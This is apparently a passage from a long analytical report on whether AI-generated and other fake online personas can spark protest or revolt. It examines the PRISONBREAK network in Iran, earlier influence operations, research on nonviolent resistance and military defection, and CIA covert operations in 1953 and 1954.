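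In a later Hong Kong experiment, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues paid some students to attend the 2017 march (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2021). The payments also raised attendance the following year, but only among students who had enough other paid students in their social circle. This lasting effect seems to have come from marching with friends, which fake personas can't provide.

The cascade argument therefore needs a condition that its simplest versions leave out. Faked support should help where people's fear of protesting alone outweighs their sense that enough others will go without them, which is more likely early in a dangerous revolt than before a routine march. The Hong Kong result also suggests that a false headcount can attract people or keep them at home, whereas a false time and place can help them meet whatever their motives are.

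### Two attempts before AI

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the Twitter operation of 2016, also tried to bring Americans onto the streets. It ran a Facebook page called Heart of Texas, which posed as a group of Texan patriots, and another called United Muslims of America. Each had hundreds of thousands of followers. Heart of Texas announced a rally against the "Islamization" of Texas, to be held outside an Islamic centre in Houston on 21 May 2016, and United Muslims of America announced one in support of Islam for the same place and time.

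Around a dozen people came to the first rally and several dozen came to oppose it. The two sides shouted at each other across the street. Richard Burr, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, said in November 2017 that the whole event had cost Russia about $200 in advertising.

Houston shows that invented organisers can get real people to a particular street at a particular time, but also that few of a page's followers may come. A dozen people is about one in 20,000 of Heart of Texas's roughly quarter of a million followers. Some of the counter-protesters may have come because local activists had told them about the first rally, in which case the Russian operators were only partly responsible for their turnout.

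Turnout at the agency's other events varied. Facebook told the Senate that the agency's pages had created 129 events and that about 62,500 users had marked themselves as going, but the company couldn't say how many went. Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference in the election found that some rallies drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds. Because the Russian operators couldn't appear in person, they looked for Americans to run the events.

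Their largest reported success came four days after the 2016 election, when thousands of people joined a march to Trump Tower in New York that a page run by the agency had promoted. But opponents of Donald Trump had been demonstrating in American cities since the day after the vote, so many of the marchers would probably have marched that week anyway.

From 2010 to 2012, the US Agency for International Development funded ZunZuneo, a text-message network in Cuba similar to Twitter. In 2014 the Associated Press revealed, from internal documents, that contractors had hidden the American role behind foreign companies. They planned to attract users with football, music and weather, and to introduce political content once the audience was large enough. According to one document, the hope was that users would form "smart mobs", crowds that gather at short notice, which might put pressure on the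 Cuban government. The agency acknowledged that it had been discreet about the programme but denied that it was covert or meant to start an uprising.

ZunZuneo differed from a network of personas because its users were real Cubans who wrote their own messages. They were deceived about who owned the network and why it existed. Given the VK study, relying on real users was a sensible choice, since a network of real acquaintances can help people coordinate in ways that a crowd of strangers can't. But Enikolopov and colleagues found that VK affected protests only above a certain number of users, and ZunZuneo reached only about 40,000 people in a country of 11 million. It closed when the money ran out, and the published documents don't show that it ever brought a crowd onto the street.

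## What happened when AI personas called for revolt in Iran?

The closest known attempt at an AI-astroturfed rebellion took place in Iran in 2025. A network of fake accounts on X posed as ordinary Iranians, posted AI-made videos and false news reports, and called for the overthrow of the Islamic Republic. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) named the network PRISONBREAK. In its most ambitious call, the network urged the people of Tehran to free the inmates of a prison that Israel had just bombed, but no crowd came. Six months later Iranians did rise up in enormous numbers, which raises the question of whether fake accounts contributed.

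### The PRISONBREAK accounts

The researchers confirmed 53 accounts in the network. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who later tracked the Bluesky hijackings, had found the first 37. The researchers write that all the accounts were created in 2023, but their list gives February 2025 for one. Until January 2025 the accounts did little except share a few of other people's posts. About 99.5% of the network's activity came after that.

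The email addresses are better evidence than dormant accounts becoming active together, which is suspicious but can also happen when a political crisis brings real people back to a platform. About half the accounts had registered with addresses at the same domain, which the researchers could not match to any common provider. Strangers would be unlikely to all choose the same obscure domain. At least 75% of the posts came from X's website, although most people use X on their phones. Posting increased at about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time and declined after 6:30 p.m. Thirty of the profile pictures partly or completely hid the person's face, and most of the pictures also appeared on Pinterest, an image-sharing site.

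Together these clues suggest that employees ran the accounts during office hours. AI made many of the network's videos, but the researchers found no sign of AI agents running the accounts, so PRISONBREAK belongs no higher than the second level of the autonomy ladder.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, at the start of the Twelve-Day War. That day the accounts shared at least nine posts showing supposed unrest, including burning military vehicles. Two days later they told Iranians to withdraw their savings, claiming that officials were stealing the money and fleeing. At least two of these posts showed long queues at banks and had signs of AI generation, such as a body that blurred and lost its shape. Fakes can start a bank run more easily than an uprising, because withdrawing money takes no courage and false reports of queues can send people to the bank.

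On 16 June an account called KarNiloufar posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article about senior officials leaving the country. The account claimed that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes, which would explain why nobody could find it. The BBC told the researchers that it had never published the article. The network also posted two fake BBC Persian videos. One of them, posted after the prison bombing, included the network's own AI-made footage of the attack, making it look as if the BBC had confirmed the footage.

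From 20 to 22 June the accounts asked people to shout "Death to Khamenei" (Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader) from their balconies at 8 p.m. Iranians had protested this way before. Shouting from home is safer than marching, and neighbours who hear it learn that someone nearby shares their view, so the shouting could be a good first step in a cascade.

The network supported the appeal with at least nine videos of people supposedly taking part. Each drew between 20,000 and 60,000 views, far more than the network's usual posts. Three accounts presented videos as scenes from their own neighbourhoods, but unrelated accounts had posted the same footage five or six days earlier. In another video, the footage looped but the audio did not, and the audio seemed to come from a clip that VOA Farsi, an American broadcaster, had shared.

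The researchers couldn't establish whether the original recordings were genuine. If they were, some Iranians had been shouting from their homes before the network's appeal, and the personas were exaggerating a real protest. Anyone in Tehran could check the claim about their own street by opening a window at eight o'clock, but they couldn't check the rest of the city that way.

### Evin Prison, 23 June 2025

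Evin Prison in Tehran holds many of Iran's political prisoners and is notorious for torture. Israel bombed the prison the day before the ceasefire, calling the prison a symbol of oppression. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. The start and end times of the strikes below come from Human Rights Watch, and the rest from Fittarelli and colleagues.

| Time in Tehran | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
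| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentions an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | KarNiloufar posts an AI-made video of a strike on the prison entrance |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the damage appears on X |
| 12:09 | An account outside the network, TelAviv_Tehran, posts an AI-made video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

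Several international news outlets published the 12:05 video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. Other personas said they had heard the explosions. Once the calls to free the prisoners began, some accounts assured readers that the area was safe.

Almost nobody responded to these calls. The exception was a post by KarNiloufar with a professionally edited video that mixed AI-generated scenes with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners. It received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but no crowd went to free the prisoners. That afternoon, security forces took control of the prison and moved the inmates elsewhere.

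The 46,000 views are a poor measure of how many people in Tehran saw the appeal. Iran blocks X, so people there need special software to use it, while millions of Iranians abroad can see the posts without it. The network also shared posts in X's discussion groups, including one with 17,600 members who promise to follow one another, and may have paid for promotion. The researchers examined 83 of the accounts that had shared a post by TelAviv_Tehran. Seventy appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

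Even a large real audience might have stayed at home. The appeal asked unarmed people to walk to a prison under military attack, on the word of strangers, with no sign that anyone else was going. It also presented the bombing as a liberation, whereas prominent Iranian human rights defenders, including Nobel Peace Prize winner Narges Mohammadi, condemned it. The people who cared most about the prisoners therefore had good reason to be angry with the side the personas were helping.

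The operation continued after the ceasefire with posts about unpaid salaries, power cuts and the water shortage. In August 2025 it circulated an AI-made video in which three well-known singers appeared to perform a protest song with new words calling for revolution. All three had been in prison for supporting the protests of 2022, and one had received a death sentence that a court later overturned. The government could therefore punish them for words they had never sung. The video had 466 views on YouTube when the researchers checked.

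In a podcast interview published by Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group behind the investigation, Fittarelli said the campaign "never had any traction in real life". That fits what happened at Evin. The network did better with journalists than with the public, because a newsroom can republish a video in minutes without physical risk.

### Who was behind it

Fittarelli and colleagues checked three explanations against the same evidence. They judged it most likely that an Israeli government agency ran the network, either directly or through a closely supervised contractor. They gave the US government a "medium-high" likelihood and any other government a low one. These labels make sense as a ranking but not as probabilities, since two competing explanations can't both be more likely than not.

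Timing is the strongest evidence for Israeli involvement. The AI-made video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, while bombs were still falling, and an edited video calling for the prisoners' release followed within an hour of the last strike. The researchers accept that a professional team might have produced the videos without advance notice, but think it much more likely that the operators knew about the strikes beforehand. Few people outside the Israeli government and its closest partners would have known. The post at 11:52 is weak evidence, because the strikes had been going on for 35 minutes and anyone within earshot could have reported them.

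The evidence against an American operation is weaker. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fake video, but news organisations had believed it too, so he may have made the same mistake. The network's working hours fit Israel, but also much of the Middle East and eastern Europe. The researchers add that American officials apparently didn't know in advance about Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Qatar that September. But that is weak evidence about June, when the United States had bombed Iran the day before the attack on Evin. The network's promotion of TelAviv_Tehran, which advocates friendship between Israelis and Iranians, is clearer evidence of an Israeli operation.

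X holds records, such as where the operators logged in, that could help to identify who ran the network. The researchers sent the company their list of accounts on 30 September 2025 but had received no reply when they published, so they could not attribute the network conclusively.

Later evidence made Israeli responsibility more plausible. In May 2026 the founder of an influence branch inside the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave an interview under the initial "O". *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026) describes a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts that spread material meant to destabilise the Iranian government. The branch, set up in 2021, also worked with real online influencers and used AI to create fake ones.

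This shows that an Israeli agency had the means and the intention to run something like PRISONBREAK, but it doesn't connect the branch to those 53 accounts. The timing also fits badly, since Ilnai writes that regime change became a Mossad objective only in the months after June 2025, and PRISONBREAK was already calling for revolution during the June war. Another agency or a contractor may have run the network, or the Mossad's account of its aims may be incomplete.

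O. also had reasons to make the branch's work sound effective. The interview credits it with bringing down Rostam Ghasemi, an Iranian minister, in November 2022. During protests over the compulsory headscarf, the Mossad leaked a photograph of Ghasemi abroad, embracing a woman without a headscarf. He resigned within days, officially for health reasons, and reportedly died of cancer a few months later, so the official explanation may have been at least partly true. If the leak did lead to his resignation, this genuine photograph had more effect than anything PRISONBREAK fabricated.

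The branch also released real pictures of Mossad agents inside Iran during the June war. O. said the aim was to show Iranians that their government was not all-knowing, and so reduce the fear that kept them off the streets. The security services responded by arresting hundreds of people as Israeli spies. The Mossad says none of them worked for it. If so, the operation led to the arrest of Iranians who were not its agents.

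### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

A second operation promoted a possible replacement for the government, Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, whom the revolution of 1978–79 overthrew. The Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker found that the operation was based in Israel and had hired native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram, with AI tools to help write the posts. Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025) summarises their findings, which came from sources with direct knowledge of the project.

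Dawn reports that a private body that receives Israeli government support paid for the campaign, while L'Orient Today describes it as supported and funded by Israel. Dawn's more detailed version is safer to rely on, because an organisation can receive public money without acting on government orders.

Some of the people involved also felt pressure to promote Gila Gamliel, the Israeli minister who had hosted Pahlavi's visit in early 2023. One AI-made video showed Gamliel, Pahlavi and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu walking through a "Free Tehran". The video seems unlikely to have helped Pahlavi with Iranians who distrust Israel, but it might have pleased Gamliel, and it may have been meant partly for the people funding the campaign.

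The two operations overlapped. Some PRISONBREAK accounts used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared Pahlavi's speeches. The operations may have shared an operator or client, or two separate teams may have been pursuing similar aims.

Pahlavi also has real supporters, and the fake accounts make it harder to tell how many. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told the investigators that Iranians want change but that restoring the monarchy is not a popular demand. Zimmt also thought the campaign helped Khamenei, who could present the opposition as a foreign plan to turn Iran into a client state.

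### The protests that began in December 2025

On 28 December 2025, shopkeepers and merchants in Tehran's Grand Bazaar began the largest uprising in Iran since the 1979 revolution. Iran's currency had collapsed to about 1.45 million rials to the dollar, which hit businesses that depend on imports especially hard. According to official figures, inflation was 42% in December and food prices had risen 72% in a year. People also faced shortages of water, gas and electricity, and United Nations sanctions had returned in September.

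University students joined the merchants, and the protests spread to all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities. The protesters' demands shifted from prices to the end of the Islamic Republic. On 8 January 2026 the protests grew sharply after Pahlavi called on people to demonstrate together. The size of the street crowds is little easier to establish than the numbers online. An unnamed European diplomat, citing intelligence, put the turnout at 1.5 million in Tehran that day and five million across the country, about one Iranian in twenty, by the next. Iran International, an opposition television channel based abroad, also reports at least five million. Estimates of a government-backed counter-demonstration in Tehran range from 10,000 to 500,000.

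The authorities cut off the internet and telephone services on 8 January, and security forces fired on the crowds. The protests had mostly ended by 16 January. The death toll remains disputed.

| Reported deaths | Source of the figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 | The Iranian government | It ordered the crackdown |
| 7,015 | HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States | It counts only confirmed deaths, and 11,744 more cases were under review in February |
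| 30,000 to 36,500 | Local health officials cited by Time, The Guardian and Iran International | These are estimates for 8 and 9 January alone, and Iran International supports the opposition |
| At least 43,000 | The International Centre for Human Rights, a campaign group | This is also an estimate |

The highest figure is almost fourteen times the lowest. If all the cases HRANA was reviewing proved to be deaths, its total would be 18,759, six times the government's figure but well below the health officials' estimates. The blackout prevented families, hospitals and journalists from comparing what they knew, so the death toll could be either concealed or exaggerated.

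### Did fake accounts help to cause the protests?

PRISONBREAK called for a revolt throughout the summer of 2025, but few people responded in June, when it made its most urgent appeals. Iranians revolted that winter after the currency collapsed, and the protests began among merchants whose livelihoods depended on it. Iranians evidently didn't need fake personas to make them unhappy, since they had also protested in large numbers in 2022, and truck drivers had blocked roads in May 2025.

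People familiar with the Mossad's work also deny that it started the protests. One of them told Ilnai that the influence branch had concentrated on young people and Pahlavi's supporters, and that the unrest in the bazaar took it by surprise. "We had no connection to it," the source said. The Mossad could have gained by claiming credit, because it was trying to show that its influence work succeeded, although an intelligence service might deny its part in an uprising to protect the people involved. The timing also supports the denial. The Mossad had been preparing for military action in May 2026, and Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, later said that the protests led Israel to bring its attack forward.

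The clearest foreign contribution to the unrest was economic. In February 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a Senate committee that American policy had created a dollar shortage in Iran, and linked the shortage to the inflation that brought people onto the streets. Sanctions can worsen a real grievance without any deception. Iran's own economic mismanagement also contributed, so Bessent may have overstated the effect of American policy.

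Fake accounts may still have influenced how the protests developed. They had spent months promoting Pahlavi, and the protests grew after he called for a joint demonstration. A leaderless movement needs a way to agree on a date, and a well-known figure can set one even for people who don't want a king. If the campaign made Pahlavi seem the obvious person to follow, it could have affected whose call people answered without making anyone angrier. But Pahlavi was famous before the campaign, and Persian-language television channels abroad had given him a large audience. The protests had also been growing for eleven days, so turnout might have risen on 8 January without his call.

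To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which Iranians had seen the fake accounts and whether those people were more likely to protest than similar people who had not. The VK study made a similar comparison between Russian cities. Fittarelli and colleagues had data only on views, likes and shares, and did not try to measure an effect on protest.

After 8 January, the blackout prevented personas on X from reaching most people inside Iran, though satellite television still could. The posts continued to circulate abroad while most of the people who could have contradicted them were offline. Fake accounts may therefore have misled foreign audiences about the protests more than they misled the people taking part.

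### Fake accounts on both sides

Iran's government also runs influence operations, and Fittarelli and colleagues note that these have targeted Iranians abroad and international audiences. Meta and Anthropic reported in 2026 that they had disrupted Iranian operations, though each had an interest in showing that it could catch them. Their reports don't establish how many fake accounts defended the government in Persian during the protests. A government that controls television and can shut down the internet has less need for fake supporters at home.

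The accusations continued through 2026. Iran's state-owned Press TV published *Fake accounts promoting Pahlavi, Netanyahu part of ‘coordinated political manipulation’* (2026) on 10 November, a week before a new wave of protests. It quoted a researcher, Toossi, who argued that such operations had gone on for years, particularly since 2022. Press TV has an interest in the matter, but the Israeli newspapers' investigation supports the general claim that fake accounts have promoted Pahlavi. However, the students who called for Pahlavi's return on Iranian campuses in February 2026 were real people, and some faced arrest for it.

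The scale of the Mossad's network is unknown. Ilnai doesn't say how many accounts it had or how large their audience was, and reports only praise from people who knew the operation. The 53 accounts in PRISONBREAK are much better documented because outside researchers published the list and explained how they identified the accounts.

### The war and the calls for an uprising

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Donald Trump told Iranians to shelter during the bombing and then take over their government. Netanyahu said the attacks would create the conditions for Iranians to overthrow it. Iran International reported that hackers had interrupted state television with speeches by Trump, Netanyahu and Pahlavi. The fake accounts were now a small part of a campaign that also used air strikes, assassinations and open appeals from heads of government.

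*Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran* (Eyal, 2026) describes a broader Israeli plan that included preparations for a Kurdish invasion and mass protests, with former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as a possible new leader. DW relays reports of secret contacts with him, including a meeting in Budapest. The United States halted the central operation, so the plan was never fully carried out.

Accounts differ on what the Mossad promised. American officials told The New York Times that the agency's director, David Barnea, had assured Netanyahu that Israel could quickly stir up opposition, according to Ynetnews' *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short*. But according to Eyal, a Mossad presentation to the Israeli security cabinet gave a period of "one to three years", although one minister came away expecting something rapid. O. doubted that Barnea had promised a collapse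 during the war. These accounts appeared after Iran's government had survived the first attacks, when everyone involved had a reason to remember the forecast in a way that suited them.

No mass uprising came. *Israeli plan to trigger Iranian uprising has failed to materialize* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the New York Times reached this conclusion after three weeks of fighting. *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* (Malekafzali, 2026), an opinion article published in August, goes further, saying that no Iranian city had a major protest during the war. There were smaller protests. Students had been demonstrating since 21 February, some people celebrated Khamenei's death, and others shouted from rooftops at night. After Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March, people in residential areas chanted "Death to Mojtaba". In mid-March, security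 forces fired to break up crowds celebrating a traditional fire festival.

In January, by contrast, millions had reportedly protested without a foreign air force to help them. The smaller response in March suggests that Iranians did not lack outside encouragement, although many other conditions had also changed. Security forces had killed thousands of people two months earlier, and intelligence officials told The New York Times that fear of them was keeping people at home. Ilnai's source agreed and said that the war had come too soon after the massacre. Bombs were also falling on the cities, and severe internet restrictions lasted until late May.

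The calls to revolt also contradicted one another. Pahlavi told supporters to leave the streets and wait at home for a "final call", while Trump told people to act once the bombing had finished. Anyone following both would have stayed indoors, and neither man named a time to come out.

No revolt followed, even under conditions as favourable as the death of the supreme leader and hackers' attacks on state television. The fake accounts may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many Iranians would have protested without them. The Mossad's supporters can argue that influence work takes longer than a war. Barnea privately predicted that the government would fall by the end of 2026 if the economic siege continued, according to people who had spoken to him. In August his successor, Roman Gofman, dismissed the heads of the agency's intelligence directorate and its Iran division.

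On 1 September, after new American attacks, Trump again urged Iranians to rise up. Protests resumed on 17 November. *Iran's Truckers Defy Official Denials as Strikes Spread* (Galestan, 2026) reports that truck drivers then went on strike, with stoppages in Shiraz, Tehran, Qazvin and Bam. The article appeared on the website of an exiled opposition group, which has an interest in making the strike look large, and Iranian officials denied the reports. In early December, the protests were continuing and the Islamic Republic was still in power.

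## What turns protest into the fall of a government?

Iran's protests in January 2026 reportedly drew five million people, more than 5% of the population, and the government survived. In Nepal four months earlier, a much smaller share of the population brought down a prime minister in two days. Large crowds help, but a ruler falls when the people who keep the government running stop doing so. These are above all soldiers and police, but also ministers, officials and business owners.

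### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built a dataset of campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 628 such campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

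The 3.5% rule comes from an earlier version of the data, in which no government had withstood a campaign with 3.5% of the population taking part in a peak event. Activists adopted the figure as a target, but Chenoweth, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), calls it a description of the past and a rule of thumb. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Bahrain's 2011 uprising failed with more than 6%, and Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds Brunei as a second exception. Iran could become a third if the estimate of five million protesters is right and the government lasts until January 2027, a year after the protests peaked.

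When 3.5% of a population is active in a movement, many more people probably sympathise with it, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Fake accounts can imitate the active minority without the wider sympathy.

Iran has about 90 million people, and 3.5% of that is about 3.15 million. The most popular PRISONBREAK appeal to free the prisoners at Evin had 46,000 views. If every view was a different person within reach of the prison, and all of them had gone, they would have made up only 1.5% of the 3.15 million target. If one in a hundred had gone, 460 people would have come. At that rate, reaching the target would have taken 315 million viewers, three and a half times the population of Iran.

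More posts can't close a gap that large, but real people recruiting one another could. A crowd of 460 that doubled every day would pass 3.15 million after thirteen days. To start that growth, the posts would have to reach people who live nearby, more of those people would have to act, and the first to arrive would have to find enough others there to stay and bring more. AI could help posts reach people nearby and perhaps, as the petition experiments suggest, help get sympathisers to act. The later doublings would depend on how many people had a grievance and how much danger they would accept.

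### Why fewer campaigns succeed

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common and less successful. Their success rate reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, it has been below 34%, compared with 8% for violent campaigns. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, but it probably counts a different set of movements, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

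In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in nonviolent movements for their declining success. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Movements relied more on marches and less on strikes, which do more economic damage. Social media let them gather a crowd before they had an organisation that could plan, negotiate or keep people involved. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Governments often infiltrate movements to provoke such violence.

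An AI network would help most with spreading a message and gathering people quickly, which recent movements already do well. It would add little to a strike, because only real workers can stop work. It could also damage a movement if its operator wanted violence, or if a government used fake personas to provoke violence.

By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments do. Harvard Magazine reports that defections among a regime's supporters, especially its security forces, have declined. Governments have learned from earlier revolutions to train soldiers and police to resist siding with a crowd, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and bring in foreign forces, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops.

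Other researchers dispute the underlying data. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) argues that failed nonviolent campaigns are easy to overlook because small peaceful movements that the police crush early attract little attention. In simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result of Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that made the findings famous. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) also found misreported results and no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. They call the evidence "surprisingly strong" in the title of their August reply, which is listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

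The dispute is mostly about whether peaceful campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. But if the data leave out failed campaigns, the overall success rate of 51% is also too high, and a campaign that began with fake accounts would be less likely to succeed than these figures suggest.

### Whether soldiers obey

In October 2000, Serbians from all over the country converged on Belgrade to demand that President Slobodan Milošević leave power. Police ignored an order to fire on them. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that some officers later explained they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Fake accounts can't produce that hesitation, because it depends on real people the police might know.

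In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) count soldiers as defecting if they desert or simply fail to carry out orders. They report that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the article that preceded the book, had expected the same but found no significant difference.

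That article also reports that nonviolent campaigns had 46 times higher odds of success when security forces defected. A campaign with equal chances of success and failure without defections would succeed about 98% of the time with them, leaving partial successes aside. Yet only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved large-scale defections, so a campaign can win without them. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish cause, because it doesn't account for the order of events. Soldiers may abandon a ruler because the ruler is already losing.

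*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded an autocrat's removal and the police could no longer contain them, so the army had to decide how to respond.

| The army's first response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale force against protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
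| Loyalty shift (refusing to use force, or backing the protesters) | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with a known result |

Of the 19 leaders who relied on force, 12 still fell, often because their own allies then removed them. In Poland in 1970, the army put down a revolt by shipyard workers, but the Communist Party's leaders soon pushed out their first secretary, Władysław Gomułka. The party stayed in power until 1989, which shows that a regime can survive its leader's fall.

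A coup can also leave protesters with new rulers. Sudan's army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protest, and further protests forced it to share power with civilians. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan then led another coup that dissolved the joint government (Neu, 2021).

Soldiers, like citizens, care about who will win. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, which compares Egypt, Bahrain and Syria, argues that even the most underprivileged troops are unlikely to defect if they believe the state can withstand the uprising. That belief grows stronger when foreign troops come to help the ruler and weaker when the opposition receives foreign support.

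A soldier who refuses an order alone may face prison or execution, but refusing is much safer when the whole unit does it. False reports that other units had changed sides could therefore matter more than false reports of a large crowd, and their audience would be a few hundred officers rather than 3.15 million citizens. But officers have their own ways of finding out what other units are doing, and the easiest armies to mislead are probably those that already doubt their government.

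### Iran, 1953

In 1953, long before AI, the CIA and Britain's MI6 used deception in a campaign to remove Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, whose government had nationalised the British-owned oil industry. An internal CIA history by Donald Wilber, one of the planners, reached The New York Times in 2000. It describes planted articles and cartoons, payments to politicians, and efforts to recruit army officers. Agents posing as communists also threatened Muslim clerics to turn them against Mossadegh.

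The first attempt failed on the night of 15 August, when troops loyal to Mossadegh arrested the officer who had come to deliver the shah's order dismissing him. The shah fled abroad. In the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski's account, a hired crowd posing as communists then rioted in Tehran, and real communists joined in, apparently unaware of who had started it. On 19 August another crowd, partly organised with CIA money, marched in support of the shah. Soldiers with tanks joined it, attacked Mossadegh's house and put General Fazlollah Zahedi in power.

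Historians still disagree about how much of this the CIA caused. Its headquarters had already concluded that the operation had failed and told its officers in Tehran to stop. Many of the clerics, merchants and officers who turned against Mossadegh had their own reasons.

Propaganda had prepared people to fear a communist takeover, and the fake riots seemed to confirm that fear. The hired crowds then gave officers an opportunity to act. But the first attempt collapsed within hours despite months of planted articles. The second succeeded when armed units joined the crowd, and that would be the hardest part of the operation to copy with a network of personas.

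### Guatemala, 1954

A year later the CIA used a fake radio station, the Voice of Liberation, against Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz. The station went on air on 1 May 1954 and claimed to be broadcasting from a rebel camp in the Guatemalan jungle, but its staff recorded many of the programmes in Miami. On 18 June an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, invaded from Honduras with fewer than 500 men, while the station reported that large rebel columns were advancing.

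The actual rebels did badly. Nick Cullather, a historian the CIA hired to write an account of the operation, describes how about 30 soldiers defeated a much larger rebel group at Gualán. Police and dock workers drove off another group at Puerto Barrios. But Árbenz resigned on 27 June because his officers would no longer fight for him.

The station directly affected the armed forces at least once. After an air force officer defected, the station's staff secretly recorded him and edited his words into an appeal to other pilots. Árbenz then grounded his air force because he feared more pilots would defect. This episode is the closest historical parallel to using fake voices to make soldiers doubt one another.

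The broadcasts exaggerated the rebel army, but the officers had stronger reasons to give up. Piero Gleijeses, a historian who interviewed many of the participants, concluded that the officers feared an American invasion if they defeated Castillo Armas. American hostility was real, and planes supplied by the CIA were already bombing Guatemalan towns.

The CIA tried a similar combination in Cuba in 1961, with another radio station and about 1,400 exiles. Fidel Castro had replaced the old army with his own supporters, who fought back and defeated the landing at the Bay of Pigs within three days.

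### How often covert regime change worked

The American operations in Iran and Guatemala are famous partly because they succeeded. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled a list of American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, including the failures. In The Washington Post in 2016, O'Rourke counted 66 covert attempts, of which 26 brought a US-backed government to power. Her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 25 successes in 64 attempts. Both counts give a success rate of 39%. The figures by method come from the 2016 count.

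| Covert method | Attempts | US-backed side took power | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed groups | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |

O'Rourke notes that many of the candidates the United States favoured in elections were ahead before it intervened, so elections may be a weaker opportunity for propaganda than they appear. Coups succeeded relatively often, partly because sponsors usually chose countries where some officers were already willing to act. Most of these operations combined propaganda with money, weapons or diplomatic pressure, so the dataset can't isolate the effect of propaganda alone.

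None of O'Rourke's three categories covers uprisings that began with propaganda alone. The closest, support for armed groups, had the lowest success rate, even though the groups were real and had weapons. AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce but hasn't made officers cheaper to recruit, and officers usually mattered more in the cases where a government fell by force.

### The coups in the Sahel

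Soldiers overthrew governments in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in 2023. Russia gained from these coups, as the new rulers expelled French troops and turned to Moscow for help. YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026), an article from an activist outlet, reports that the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, had found 189 disinformation campaigns in Africa by March 2024 and linked 80 of them to Russian sponsors.

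Some pro-Russian messaging came before the coups. Activists in Mali had been calling for Russian military help for several years before 2020. Such campaigns may have made elected governments look like servants of France, and so given soldiers more reason to expect public support for a coup.

The immediate causes of the Sahel coups were grievances that soldiers knew firsthand, without needing fake accounts to inform them. Mali's 2020 coup began as a mutiny after months of large protests over disputed elections and insecurity. In Burkina Faso, jihadists killed about 50 gendarmes at Inata in November 2021, after the unit had reported that it was running out of food. Soldiers mutinied two months later. In Niger, the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, seized power when the president was reportedly planning to dismiss him.

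The evidence of coordinated messaging is stronger after the coups than before them. The analytics company Logically followed 45 Telegram channels linked to the Russian state or the mercenary group Wagner, and found that their content about Niger rose by more than 6,000% in the month after the coup. This fits a network reacting to the coup better than one that had been preparing it, although a large rise would follow any major news event. In January 2023, videos of AI-generated presenters urged Africans to support Burkina Faso's junta, which had taken power four months earlier.

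In October 2022, a false or unproven claim brought people onto the streets during a coup in Burkina Faso. Soldiers said on state television that Paul-Henri Damiba, the ruler they were removing, was planning a counterattack from a French base. France denied it, and crowds attacked the French embassy. Social media helped spread the story, but the soldiers had made the claim under their own names, on a television station they controlled.

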